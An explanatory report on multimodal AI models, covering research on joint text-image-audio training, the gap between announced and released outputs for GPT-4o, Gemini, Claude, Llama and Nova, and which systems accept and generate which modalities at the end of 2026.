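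Results are less clear for models that also generate images. Tong and colleagues trained such models from scratch, each on 520 billion text tokens and as many tokens from other media, and compared them with a model trained on the text alone. Adding video without captions slightly improved text prediction on ordinary web pages. Adding captioned images made it worse, which the team attributes to the unusual style of the captions rather than to the images. On a less familiar collection of notes, every mixture did somewhat worse than text alone.

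*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from researchers at Meta and Oxford, measured how each kind of training data affects a model's other abilities. The team held one kind at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion of another. Adding text improved both visual understanding and image generation. Adding training on describing images also improved generation, but made the model slightly worse at text. Adding training on generating images had no clear effect on text or visual understanding.

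The team tested what kind of knowledge transfers between tasks by using computer-drawn scenes of simple objects and removing one concept from one task. A model that had learned about yellow only by answering questions couldn't draw yellow things, and one that had learned it only by drawing couldn't answer questions about it. Knowledge of size, number and position partly transferred from understanding to drawing, but hardly at all in the other direction. However, a model that had already drawn a colour or shape learned to answer questions about it faster.

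Other experiments found clearer benefits from generation. Wu and colleagues trained a model on geometry problems and then added practice at drawing and editing diagrams. Its score on one geometry test rose from 59.9% to 65.4%. Part of the gain could have come from seeing more diagrams, so the team also turned the drawing examples into written descriptions and trained on those, which raised the score to 63.6%. On a second geometry test, the descriptions worked slightly better than drawing, but drawing worked better on both general mathematics tests.

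*UMM-JEPA* (2026) reports a larger effect from training a model to predict hidden parts of an image's internal representation. This model averaged 51.7 over 16 visual tests and 61.3 on text, compared with 46.4 and 59.2 for a model trained only for understanding. It also learned from 10 billion more tokens of captioned images, so these figures don't isolate the effect of generation.

Together, the experiments suggest that learning to draw helps a model's understanding mainly when both tasks need the same information, such as the angles in a diagram. It probably does little for the model's general knowledge.

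### Specialists inside one network

Whether modalities compete also depends on which weights they share. In Meta and Oxford experiments that used plain blocks of colour as images, sharing all weights between text and images raised perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, by 0.27 compared with training on text alone. Giving each modality its own feed-forward layers, which process one position at a time, lowered it by 0.21. Separating the attention layers as well removed most of that gain. With real photographs, separate feed-forward layers reduced the competition, but perplexity was still 0.075 higher than with training on text alone.

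Wu and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the work, all starting from the same small language model. In the table, "separate" means one copy of the model learned only to understand images and another learned only to generate them.

| Design | Training | Reading text in images | Visual and spatial detail | Match between image and prompt | Predicted human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
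| All weights shared | Separate | 72.0 | 60.7 | 51.2 | 7.05 |
| All weights shared | Joint | 72.1 | 61.8 | 51.0 | 5.92 |
| Own weights for all images | Separate | 66.8 | 59.5 | 57.6 | 7.72 |
| Own weights for all images | Joint | 62.1 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 7.97 |
| Own weights only for images being generated | Joint | 72.1 | 62.4 | 64.0 | 7.90 |

When all weights were shared, joint training improved understanding but produced less appealing pictures. When all images had separate weights, it improved generation but hurt understanding. The last design largely avoided this trade-off by processing finished images with the language model's weights and using new weights only for the image being generated. It also received extra training in reconstructing partly hidden images, which may explain some of its success. BAGEL and Reka's image and video model, also called Rho-1, divide the work similarly.

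A network can also develop its own specialists. In their study of early and late fusion, Shukor and colleagues gave some models eight experts per layer and let the network learn which expert should process each token. Some experts ended up handling mostly text and others mostly images, especially in the first and last layers. This worked better than assigning one expert to text and one to images in advance. After further training on visual questions, models with experts averaged 48.2% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for ordinary early fusion and 46.8% for late fusion.

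Early-fusion and late-fusion models improved at nearly the same rate as computing increased. With ten times the computing, though, the best late-fusion model needs about 4.3 times as many parameters, and the best early-fusion model about 3.4 times as many. Early fusion also trained faster and used less memory. All of these models answered only in text, so the results don't show whether a unified model should have a separate image generator.

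Reusing an existing language model can also shorten multimodal training. Shukor and colleagues compared multimodal training from scratch with training that started from a language model already trained on over 2 trillion tokens. The models trained from scratch caught up on captions within 100 billion tokens, but needed up to a trillion to catch up on text and on documents that mix text with images.

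The Meta and Oxford team argues that adding images late in training makes a model worse at visual tasks. In its experiments, models that trained longer on text alone did worse on those tasks. But every model trained on a trillion tokens in total, so a later start also meant less visual data, with 100 billion tokens for the latest start and 500 billion for the earliest. In a separate experiment with equal visual training, models with more text training attended less to image tokens. This supports the team's explanation, although the experiment measured attention inside the model and not the quality of its answers.

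### Against the best specialists

A unified model could gain from joint training and still perform worse than a product built for one task. Speech allows a fairly direct comparison. Alibaba tested Qwen3-Omni against dedicated speech generators from MiniMax and ElevenLabs in ten languages, measuring how many words a transcriber got wrong in the generated speech and how closely the voice matched a sample.

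| Language | Qwen3-Omni, word errors | MiniMax, word errors | ElevenLabs, word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.07% | 2.16% | 2.34% |
| French | 2.51% | 4.10% | 5.22% |
| German | 0.78% | 1.91% | 0.57% |
| Spanish | 1.77% | 1.03% | 1.08% |
| Japanese | 3.63% | 3.52% | 10.65% |

When reading text aloud, Qwen3-Omni made the fewest errors in five of the ten languages tested. It matched the sample voice better than MiniMax in five languages and less well in the other five. In a separate test, the specialist CosyVoice 3 got 0.71% of words wrong in Chinese, against 1.07% for Qwen3-Omni, but Qwen3-Omni was slightly more accurate in English. An accurate voice can still sound dull, but these 2025 results show that a general model can compete with specialists at reading aloud.

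Qwen3-Omni did better still at recognising music. It identified the genre of 93.0% of clips in one collection, compared with 87.9% for the best specialist. It also scored 21.0 at recognising mood and theme, about double the best specialist's 10.9. Knowledge from text may help, since people write a lot about what makes a song sound sad. Alibaba tested only whether the model could recognise music, not whether it could compose it.

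Modaliff, a more modest case from Kieu and colleagues, uses one network with 558 million trained parameters for all six conversions between text, images and sound. The team lists six specialists as reference points for these conversions, but claims the best fidelity on most generation tasks only among any-to-any models. Modaliff also relies on existing decoders to produce images and sound, so it hasn't replaced the specialists entirely.

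For images and video, people often consult preference rankings. Visitors to a website enter a prompt, see two unlabelled results and vote for the one they prefer. The site then turns the votes into ratings. On the widely used Elo scale, the expected share of votes for system A against system B is

share for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points therefore corresponds to about 64% of the votes.

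A high position in a ranking of image generators is weak evidence for either side of this debate. The entries are finished products with different training data and budgets, and some may use another model to rewrite the prompt before drawing. Developers also keep many designs secret, so even if GPT-4o's pictures rank first, a single network might not have produced them.

Votes on single pictures also miss most of the supposed benefits of unification. A voter may prefer a beautifully lit picture of three erasers to a dull picture of one, even if the prompt asked for 3 − 2 erasers. Someone who never met the woman in the portrait may not notice that her face has changed. A ranking of edits could show voters the original photograph, but it would need a long series of edits to reveal whether the fifth version keeps the face, kitchen or poster layout of the first. It would also have to report price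 and waiting time, because a specialist that draws a slightly worse picture for a tenth of the price may be the better choice.

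## What could the flagship systems of 2024 generate, and what could people use?

A flagship is the general-purpose model that a developer presents as its most capable. Newer models have replaced the flagships of 2024, but these are still worth studying because what a model could generate, what its developer announced and what someone with an account could get were often different. The release lag is the time between a developer saying that a model can generate a modality and users being able to use that output, and it was 316 days for GPT-4o's images.

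### GPT-4o on launch day

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, it described a model that generates any combination of text, audio and images. The announcement page lists text, audio, images and video as inputs, but video may have been added later, because AI News (2024) quoted the same sentence without video a day after the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report from 8 August, includes video as an input. All three sources list the same outputs.

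Four input modalities can form 15 sets and three output modalities can form seven, so OpenAI's claim covers 15 × 7 = 105 of the 225 combinations that a fully multimodal model would handle. The other 120 all include video output, which OpenAI left to a separate model, Sora.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o included sample images. In one series, the user asks for a robot's view of its own hands typing a journal entry, then for the same page with a second entry, and finally for the robot tearing the sheet in two with the words still legible. The series suggests that GPT-4o could keep a page consistent across three images, but OpenAI chose the samples, and the public couldn't try the prompts.

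The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released that day accepted text and images but produced only text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* and Fortune (2024) both referred to its "text and image capabilities". The phrase meant that GPT-4o could take images as input, but a subscriber might well have thought it could generate them too, especially as ChatGPT did produce a picture when asked.

More than 100 testers outside OpenAI had more access. These red teamers, who look for ways to make a model misbehave, worked with successive versions of GPT-4o between early March and late June.

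| Phase | Testers | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Text, audio | Text, audio |
| 2 | 30 | Text, audio, images | Text, audio |
| 3 | 65 | Text, audio, images | Text, audio, images |
| 4 | 65 | Audio, video | Audio |

The third phase is better evidence of GPT-4o's ability to generate images than the samples are, because outsiders wrote the prompts. It also means that these outsiders were receiving images by late June at the latest, about nine months before the public did. However, the system card mostly covers speech and contains little about the quality of the images.

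### The voice trial and the wider release

ChatGPT had offered spoken conversation since September 2023, using the pipeline of three models described in the first section. Subscribers could therefore talk to ChatGPT throughout the summer of 2024, but GPT-4o wasn't generating the speech they heard.

The new voice first appeared in a live demonstration. Fortune reported that the sound frequently cut out and that the assistant made a flirtatious remark about an outfit after helping a researcher with algebra. OpenAI planned to begin a trial within weeks for subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its paid plan.

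In June, OpenAI postponed the trial of advanced Voice Mode. It had planned to give a small group access late that month but needed another month to reach its standard for launch, according to a company post quoted by 9to5Google (2024). The trial began on 30 July, 78 days after the announcement, according to another OpenAI post included in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out advanced Voice Mode* (2024).

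The wider release started on 24 September, day 134. It covered all Plus and Team subscribers, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers* lists the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein as exceptions. A subscriber in London therefore waited longer than one in New York for the same plan. (OpenAI's release notes have no entry for either the trial or the September release, so both dates rest on its social media posts.)

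OpenAI brought Advanced Voice to web browsers on 19 November. On 12 December, day 213, it began adding live video and screen sharing to the mobile apps, so a user could point a phone at a broken tap and ask about it aloud. This changed what the system could take as input, but it still replied in speech.

GPT-4o could also generate a wider range of sound than users could get from it. Users could choose among nine preset voices. During testing, the model had occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice, so it could clearly produce others. OpenAI added a classifier that stops the output if the voice departs from the chosen one. It also built filters to block music, and for the trial it instructed the model not to sing.

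### What programmers could call

Programmers use a model through an application programming interface, or API, which lets their software send it requests. On launch day, they could send GPT-4o text and images and get text back. OpenAI said it would offer audio and video to a small group of trusted partners within weeks.

Audio became available to all paying developers as a public beta on 1 October, day 141. OpenAI's *Introducing the Realtime API* (2024) explains that the API keeps a connection open and streams speech in both directions, so a customer can interrupt an automated helpline. A slower option followed on 17 October, day 157, which lets developers send text or a recording in an ordinary request and choose to receive text, audio or both.

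Each option had its own version of the model, and neither version accepted images at first. That left a gap between what OpenAI had announced and what a programmer could build:

- The standard GPT-4o accepted text, images or both and returned text, which makes three combinations.
- The audio versions accepted text, audio or both and returned text, audio or both, which makes nine.
- Text to text appears in both groups, so the total is 3 + 9 − 1 = 11.

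At the end of 2024, programmers could use 11 of the 105 combinations. They couldn't, for example, send a photograph with a spoken question and get a spoken answer in one call. OpenAI added image input to the Realtime API on 28 August 2025, according to its *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025). The API left beta the same day, 472 days after the GPT-4o announcement.

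The original prices give a rough idea of how compactly the system represents speech. OpenAI charged $100 per million tokens of audio input, or about $0.06 a minute, which works out at about 10 tokens a second. Audio output cost $200 per million tokens, or about $0.24 a minute, which works out at about 20 tokens a second. Moshi's codec, by comparison, uses 100 tokens for a second of speech. However, the tokens OpenAI bills for aren't necessarily the ones the network predicts.

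### Who drew ChatGPT's pictures?

DALL·E 3, a separate image generator, had supplied ChatGPT's pictures since October 2023, and it continued to do so for ten months after the GPT-4o announcement. A request went through several steps:

1. The user asked for a picture.
2. The chat model wrote a prompt for DALL·E 3, or refused to write one.
3. A classifier checked the prompt.
4. DALL·E 3 turned the prompt into an image by diffusion.
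5. ChatGPT displayed the image in the conversation.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists the chat model's refusal to write a prompt as a safeguard. Written prompts also lost visual detail. If a father uploaded his daughter's drawing of a five-legged dragon and asked for a painted version, DALL·E 3 would paint a different dragon that matched the description. If he then asked for a red tail, the chat model would write a new prompt, and the wings might change too.

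On 8 August 2024, OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card, which lists images among the model's outputs. The same day, it announced in its release notes that free users could now create up to two images a day with DALL·E 3. The release notes entry for 13 December, about a feature for grouping conversations into projects, lists GPT-4o as the model and DALL·E as one of the supported tools.

Someone who selected GPT-4o in 2024 and asked for a picture of a lighthouse would thus have got one. They could have mistaken the picture for evidence of OpenAI's claim about GPT-4o, although the claim itself was true.

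### Native images after 316 days

GPT-4o's built-in image generation became available in ChatGPT on 25 March 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) announces it as the default for Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, with business and education accounts to follow. DALL·E moved to a separate page within ChatGPT. Data Phoenix reported that high demand delayed access for Free users.

The father could now upload the drawing and get back that dragon, or at least a recognisable version. OpenAI says GPT-4o can use earlier text and images from the conversation and handle 10 to 20 different objects in a picture, while other systems struggle with five to eight. Generating an image could take up to a minute.

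The 316 days are how long people waited after the announcement, not necessarily how long OpenAI held back a finished feature. OpenAI attributes the quality of the images partly to "aggressive post-training", meaning further training after the main run, and some of this work may have taken place after May 2024. Testers in the spring of 2024 may well have seen worse pictures than users did a year later.

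There is also some doubt about how native the images were in practice. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as embedded "deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o, but it also describes a chat model that triggers a "4o image generation tool" and a filter that can block the tool after the model calls it. From April 2025, ChatGPT users could also generate images while talking to o3 or o4-mini, two of OpenAI's reasoning models.

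If the tool passed the whole conversation, including any uploaded pictures, to a version of GPT-4o, the generated images count as native. If o3 only wrote a request and sent it to the tool, the process was closer to the old hand-off, with a better image generator. OpenAI says that the image generator uses the conversation, which supports the first possibility, but it doesn't say exactly what the tool receives.

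Developers gained access to image generation through OpenAI's API on 23 April 2025, 345 days after GPT-4o was announced, with a model named gpt-image-1. More than 130 million people had created over 700 million images in the first week after the feature's release in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025).

In *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) remarked that OpenAI had taken more than ten months to release GPT-4o's image generation and that Gemini's had come out first. A month later, he noted that the API version used the interface built for DALL·E, although he had expected it to use the one for chat replies. A single call therefore still couldn't return "any combination of outputs", and a programmer who wanted an illustrated recipe had to request the text and the pictures separately.

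OpenAI charged about $0.19 for a high-quality square image from gpt-image-1, which is roughly 4,750 tokens at $40 per million output tokens. A low-quality image cost $0.02, or about 500 tokens. Emu3.5 uses 4,096 tokens for a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels, so 4,750 would be plausible for a model that predicts image tokens one by one. These prices don't establish how GPT-4o works, for the same reason that the audio prices don't. OpenAI shut down gpt-image-1 on 23 October 2026, 18 months after its release.

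### Gemini's images, announced twice

Google had described native image output before OpenAI did. Its December 2023 technical report on Gemini 1.0 presented a model that accepted text, images, audio and video and could produce images without first writing a description of them. In the report's example, the user shows the model two colours of yarn and ideas for things to make from them. The user then shows it pink and green yarn, and the model replies with text and pictures of an avocado with a pink stone and a rabbit with pink ears.

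The Gemini models that Google released to programmers that month returned only text. When Google's chatbot began generating images in February 2024, it used a separate model, Imagen 2. Like OpenAI, Google had described a language model that could generate images itself but gave users one that sent image requests to another model.

In 2024, Gemini 1.5 could accept far more text, sound and video than its predecessor, but it still answered in text. Xinhua's *Google announces Gemini 2.0 Flash* (2024) mentions this limit for the smaller version, 1.5 Flash, and TechTarget says multimodal output set Gemini 2.0 apart from all of Google's earlier language models. That is correct for the products, but the 2023 report had already claimed image output for the first generation.

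Google announced the ability again on 11 December 2024, for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Flash models were Google's faster, cheaper line and not strictly its flagships, but this one outperformed the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro on important benchmarks. *The next chapter of the Gemini era for developers* (Basu Mallick and Korevec, 2024) promised replies that could combine text, audio and images from a single API call. Developers would be able to choose from eight voices and control both what the model said and how it said it. They would also be able to edit a picture over several turns, or request a recipe with illustrations between the steps. As announced, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the same types of output as GPT-4o, plus a practical way to combine them in one reply.

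Only early testers could use the new outputs, while everyone else got text. Google's two announcements gave different impressions of how long this would last. Basu Mallick and Korevec expected a wider rollout of the image and audio output "next year", while Hassabis (2024), who leads Google DeepMind, wrote in *Introducing Gemini 2.0* that general availability would follow in January. It isn't clear whether he meant the model or every output just listed. Xinhua took the January date to cover images and audio.

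Gemini 2.0 Flash became generally available on 5 February 2025 with text output only. Google opened image output to developers at large as an experimental feature on 12 March, 91 days after the second announcement and 462 days after the first. This was 13 days before OpenAI's release, which explains Willison's remark. The Decoder also noted that OpenAI was following a recent Google release with much the same strengths, including conversational editing and legible text in images.

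Native speech took longer. Google offered it to developers in previews of the next generation, Gemini 2.5, on 20 May 2025.

### Claude and Llama: flagships that answered in text

Anthropic's Claude 3 family, released in March 2024, accepted text and images and generated text, as did Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June. Anthropic didn't claim any other output for these models, so users had access to every claimed output at release.

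Claude could still produce pictures by writing code. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic introduced Artifacts, a panel that displays the result of code next to the conversation. If a user asked for a diagram of a bicycle, Claude could write instructions in SVG, a text format for drawings, such as a circle of a certain radius at a certain position, and the browser would draw them. This works for diagrams, logos and charts, but it couldn't produce a convincing photograph. It isn't image generation in the sense used for GPT-4o, because the model outputs only text.

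Meta released Llama 3.2 on 25 September 2024. Its two larger models, with 11 billion and 90 billion parameters, accepted images and text, and its two smaller ones accepted only text. All four generated text. Anyone who met the licence terms could download the weights, but the terms for the two image-reading models excluded people and companies based in the European Union. Meta had removed image output from Chameleon before releasing it, but Llama 3.2 had none to remove, because Meta had built the image-reading models by attaching an image encoder to an existing text model and had not trained them to produce images.

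Some leading models of 2024, including these two families, could generate only text and had no hidden ability to produce images or speech.

### Amazon's promise of an any-to-any model

On 3 December 2024, Amazon introduced a family of models called Nova. Nova Lite and Nova Pro accepted text, images and video and generated text, while Nova Canvas generated images and Nova Reel generated short videos. Customers therefore needed three different models to generate text, images and video. Amazon also described a future product that went further than what OpenAI or Google had announced.

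Amazon also planned to release a model for spoken conversation in the first quarter of 2025 and, by the middle of the year, one that could both accept and generate text, images, audio and video. Even as announced, neither GPT-4o nor Gemini 2.0 Flash could do both for all four modalities.

The speech model, Nova Sonic, came out on 8 April 2025, about a week late. The any-to-any model didn't appear by mid-year as promised. On 2 December 2025, about five months after that date, Amazon previewed Nova 2 Omni, which accepts text, images, video and speech and generates text and images. It combined a language model and an image generator in one system, which was a step towards the original plan, but it lacked two of the four promised outputs.

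### The release lags in days

Each lag in the table is the time from the developer's first statement about the output to the release named in the third column. Public betas, previews and experimental features count as releases if developers in general could use them, but trials for selected testers don't.

| Output | Announced | Released | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, speech in ChatGPT | 13 May 2024 | 24 September 2024, for Plus and Team | 134 |
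| GPT-4o, speech for programmers | 13 May 2024 | 1 October 2024 | 141 |
| GPT-4o, images in ChatGPT | 13 May 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 316 |
| GPT-4o, images for programmers | 13 May 2024 | 23 April 2025 | 345 |
| Gemini, images, from the 1.0 report | 6 December 2023 | 12 March 2025, with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 462 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, images | 11 December 2024 | 12 March 2025 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, native speech | 11 December 2024 | 20 May 2025, with Gemini 2.5 | 160 |
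| Nova, speech | 3 December 2024, as a plan | 8 April 2025 | 126 |
| Nova, all four outputs | 3 December 2024, as a plan | 2 December 2025, text and images only | 364, incomplete |

A lag may be short because the developer announced the output late, rather than because it worked quickly. Google's image lag is 91 or 462 days, depending on which announcement it is counted from, and the longer figure spans two generations of models. Amazon's figures measure how long it took to build a product, since the company hadn't said that the models already existed. The GPT-4o rows are the easiest to interpret, because outside testers had received both speech and images from the model by the end of June 2024.

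## Which systems accept and generate what at the end of 2026?

The strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic accept text and images and generate only text. GPT-4o offered programmers the same inputs and outputs when it launched in May 2024. Other current systems generate speech, images or video, but none in the table generates all four modalities.

| System | Date | Accepts | Generates | Missing outputs |
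|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 17 November 2026 | Text, images | Text | Images, audio, video |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | Text, images | Text | Images, audio, video |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 (Google) | 30 July 2026 | All four | Text | Images, audio, video |
| Gemma 4 26B (Google, open) | 3 April 2026 | Text, images | Text | Images, audio, video |
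| GPT-Live 1 (OpenAI) | July 2026 | Text, audio | Text, audio | Images, video |
| gpt-realtime-2 (OpenAI) | May 2026 | Text, images, audio | Text, audio | Images, video |
| Qwen3.8-Omni (Alibaba) | 2026 | All four | Text, audio | Images, video |
| Nova 2 Omni (Amazon) | 2 December 2025 | All four | Text, images | Audio, video |
| Rho-1 (Reka) | October 2026 | Text, images, video | Text, images, video | Audio |
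| FLUX 3 (Black Forest Labs) | 2026 | All four | Images, video with sound | Text |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash (Google) | 27 August 2026 | Text, images, video | Text, video with sound | Images |

In the table, a video's soundtrack counts as audio. Most dates are release dates, but Claude's is the date of Anthropic's overview of its models, and Gemini Robotics-ER 2's is the date of its model card, a developer's short description of a model.

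### The strongest general models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a reference page for programmers, lists text and images as inputs and text as the only output. OpenAI also lists audio and video as unsupported for both input and output. Amazon sells access to the same model, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists speech separately, also as unsupported for both.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. It still accepts text and images and generates only text, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory's summary of OpenAI's model page. It therefore handles three combinations of inputs and outputs (text, images or both, each answered in text) out of the 225 that a fully multimodal model would handle.

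Anthropic's *Models overview* lists text and images as inputs and text as the output for all four current Claude models. Claude 3 had the same inputs and output in March 2024. Anthropic has since built some of the most capable models in the world without adding a modality.

A long list of modalities is a poor guide to general ability. In Google's open Gemma 4 family, the small models accept more types of input than the 26-billion-parameter model. The larger model accepts text and images, while only the small ones also accept audio, according to Google Cloud's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT*. All of them answer in text.

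Programs can work around some missing inputs, but the workarounds can lose important information. Suppose a mechanic has a ten-second video of an engine that rattles when it idles. A program can send Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra stills from the video and a transcript of what the mechanic said. Neither includes the sound of the rattle, so the model would have to diagnose the engine from its appearance.

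Gemini 4 Argon probably answers in text, though the evidence is less direct. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists it separately from an image model (Nano Banana 2.1), a group of speech models (Gemini 3.8 Audio) and a music generator (Lyria 3.5). Google would have less need for these separate models if its main model produced pictures and speech for users. Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a robot-control model built on the earlier Gemini 3.5 Flash, accepts any mixture of text, images, video and audio but outputs only text (Google DeepMind, 2026).

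Models with separate entries in the index can share a design. The index has a card for Gemini 3 Pro and another, dated two days later, for Gemini 3 Pro Image. The shared name suggests that Google tuned and released two versions of the same network, one for text and one for images. In 2024, OpenAI similarly offered programmers one version of GPT-4o for text and images and others for audio. If Gemini 4 follows this pattern, its underlying network may be able to generate more types of output than Gemini 4 Argon does.

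### Pictures from a model that generates only text

GPT-6 Astra can't return an image as its own output, but it can call an image generator and include the result in its answer. OpenAI's reference page for the model lists image generation as unsupported under endpoints (the addresses where programs send requests) and as supported under tools the model can use while answering.

A teacher who asks for a worksheet on volcanoes with a labelled cross-section can therefore get both the text and the drawing. By the checklist in the second section, this resembles Alder, the invented system whose app adds pictures to a text-output model's replies, although to the teacher it looks like a mixed reply from one model. Calling the generator a "tool" doesn't specify whether it receives only a written request or also any photographs the teacher has uploaded.

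When OpenAI announced GPT-4o, it had assigned video to a separate model, Sora, which it has since given up. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported in March that the app, website and API would all close. The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026* gave the planned dates as 26 April for the app and website and 24 September for the API. In this one respect, OpenAI's range of outputs has shrunk since 2024.

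### Voice as a separate model

OpenAI's voice models generate sound themselves, but they are separate from GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* lists text and audio as both inputs and outputs and marks images and video as unsupported. GPT-Live 1 listens and speaks at the same time, as Moshi does, and sends harder reasoning to a backend model.

OpenAI lists text, audio and images as inputs for the older *gpt-realtime-2*, and text and audio as outputs. If every listed combination works, the model covers 7 × 3 = 21 of the 225 combinations of inputs and outputs. At the end of 2024, programmers could get 11 from all versions of GPT-4o together. GPT-Live 1 has better conversational timing but accepts fewer kinds of input, so it covers 3 × 3 = 9.

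ChatGPT differs from both lists because the app adds its own abilities. When GPT-Live replaced Advanced Voice Mode in July, users could still upload images and files during a conversation, and the app displayed cards with maps, weather or sports results. DeepLearning.AI's *One model talks, another one thinks* describes the voice models as accepting and generating speech, and attributes the cards to the app. GPT-Live launched without live video or screen sharing. OpenAI said it was working on both and kept them in the older voice modes, so users had to switch back to those modes to use them.

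ChatGPT and the API also offer different GPT-Live models. LLM Reference's *GPT-Live Models by OpenAI* lists two newer models, GPT-Live-1.1 and GPT-Live-1.1 Quip, which arrived in ChatGPT in October. It lists only one of the family's four models, GPT-Live-1, as available through the API.

The price of generated speech has fallen. OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for a GPT-Live 1 session, so a ten-minute call costs $0.50, plus the cost of the backend model. At the GPT-4o audio prices of October 2024, the same call would have cost about $1.50 if each side talked for half the time (five minutes of input at $0.06 a minute and five of output at $0.24).

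### Gemini Omni: anything from any input, starting with video

In May 2026, Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* announced a model that can "create anything from any input", starting with video, and said that outputs like image and audio would follow "in time". The first version, Gemini Omni Flash, went to users of the Gemini app, YouTube Shorts and Google Flow, a video-making tool.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) lists text, images, audio and video as inputs and video with audio as the output. It uses the phrase "native multimodal support" only for the inputs, and describes the model as combining Gemini's intelligence with Google's generative media models. That could describe either a single network trained both to interpret inputs and to generate video, or a language model that guides a separate video generator, as Qwen-Image's language model guides its image generator.

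Google also wrote in the card that it would publish Omni's test results once programmers had access. Most of the abilities it planned to cover involve making or editing video, but the last is image generation. Google wouldn't ordinarily test a model on something it can't do at all, so by May Omni's network could probably generate still images of some quality, even though Google didn't list them as an output.

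Programmers got a preview on 30 June, with a different list of inputs and outputs. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* lists text and video as both inputs and outputs, images as input only, and audio as not supported. Version 1.1 followed on 27 August, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* has the same four entries. The model is also available through the Gemini API, where Google's *Gemini Omni Flash* lists text, images and video as inputs and video as the only output.

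| Google's description | Accepts | Generates | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card, May 2026 | Text, images, audio, video | Video with sound | 15 × 1 = 15 |
| Google Cloud, June and August 2026 | Text, images, video | Text, video | 7 × 3 = 21 |
| Gemini API, version 1.1 | Text, images, video | Video | 7 × 1 = 7 |

In the last column, every mixture of the listed inputs is assumed to work, and a video and its soundtrack count as one output. On any of the three lists, Omni covers less than a tenth of "anything from any input".

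Google Cloud's description of audio as "not supported" is confusing. It evidently refers to audio on its own, because Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash* explains that the model turns a written description into a video with audio. A musician who wants pictures to go with a recording can't send it as an audio file through either programming interface, although the model card lists audio as an input. Google Cloud does allow videos with sound of up to ten seconds, so the musician could try attaching the recording to a blank picture. The interface might accept this, but the model may not use the sound.

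Users can work around Omni's two missing outputs, still images and standalone audio, in a similar way. The shortest clip available through the Gemini API lasts three seconds at 24 frames a second, which makes 72 frames. A user who wants a picture could generate a clip and save one frame, and a user who wants only the sound of rain could keep the audio and discard the frames. The results may be worse than a dedicated model's. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Omni has trouble rendering perfectly accurate text, which is more noticeable in a poster than in a moving scene.

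The updates since then have improved video. Version 1.1 had a maximum resolution of 4K and let programmers extend a clip or have the model fill in the frames between two images. On 5 November, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced 15-second clips, better consistency and a lower price. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that subscribers to AI Ultra, Google's most expensive plan, get the new version in the Gemini app, while free users can try some of its features in Flow and Google Vids. It also reports more natural speech and closer adherence to reference images. Google still withholds the model's ability to change what people in a video are saying.

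None of these improvements adds a new kind of output. Six months after the announcement, Google still hadn't released Omni's image output or separate audio output, so for now the name "Omni" describes Google's plan for the model better than the product. Google gave no date for either output, so it hasn't missed a deadline, as Amazon did with its any-to-any model.

### Candidates for all four outputs

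Three systems in the table each lack one output. Rho-1 doesn't generate audio, FLUX 3 doesn't generate text, and Gemini Omni 1.1 doesn't generate still images. Since the other two systems generate each missing output, there doesn't seem to be one modality that a unified network can't learn to generate.

Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a network with more than a trillion parameters that understands and generates text, images, video and audio. According to the report, Baidu trained it on all four from scratch, with the single objective of predicting the next group of tokens. ERNIE 5.0 would therefore count as native by both its structure and its training. It extends the approach of Chameleon and Emu3.5 to sound and continuous video.

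*NExT-OMNI* (2025) presents a much smaller open model for the same four modalities. The model generates everything, including text, by discrete flow matching, which is related to Emu3.5's faster method for images.

These models are the best candidates for "fully multimodal" in the sense of ability. The roadmap that An and colleagues published in May 2026 has no entry with all four modalities, although both papers had already appeared. Its table must therefore either omit these models or list them with fewer modalities than their developers claim. The roadmap is a useful survey but weak evidence that no such model exists, especially as some of its entries don't fit their own categories.

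A technical report shows what developers trained a network to do, not what users can get from it, as GPT-4o's images showed. Baidu's customers have all four outputs only if ERNIE 5.0 can return pictures, audio and video without another Baidu model generating them. NExT-OMNI's developers released its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can test each output. With an open model, it is harder to determine whether the outputs are good enough to use than whether the model can produce them.

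### Accepting a picture and seeing what is in it

Every general model in the table accepts images but can still misread them. Suppose a tester gives one of these models 500 questions that people find easy, some about photographs and some about text.

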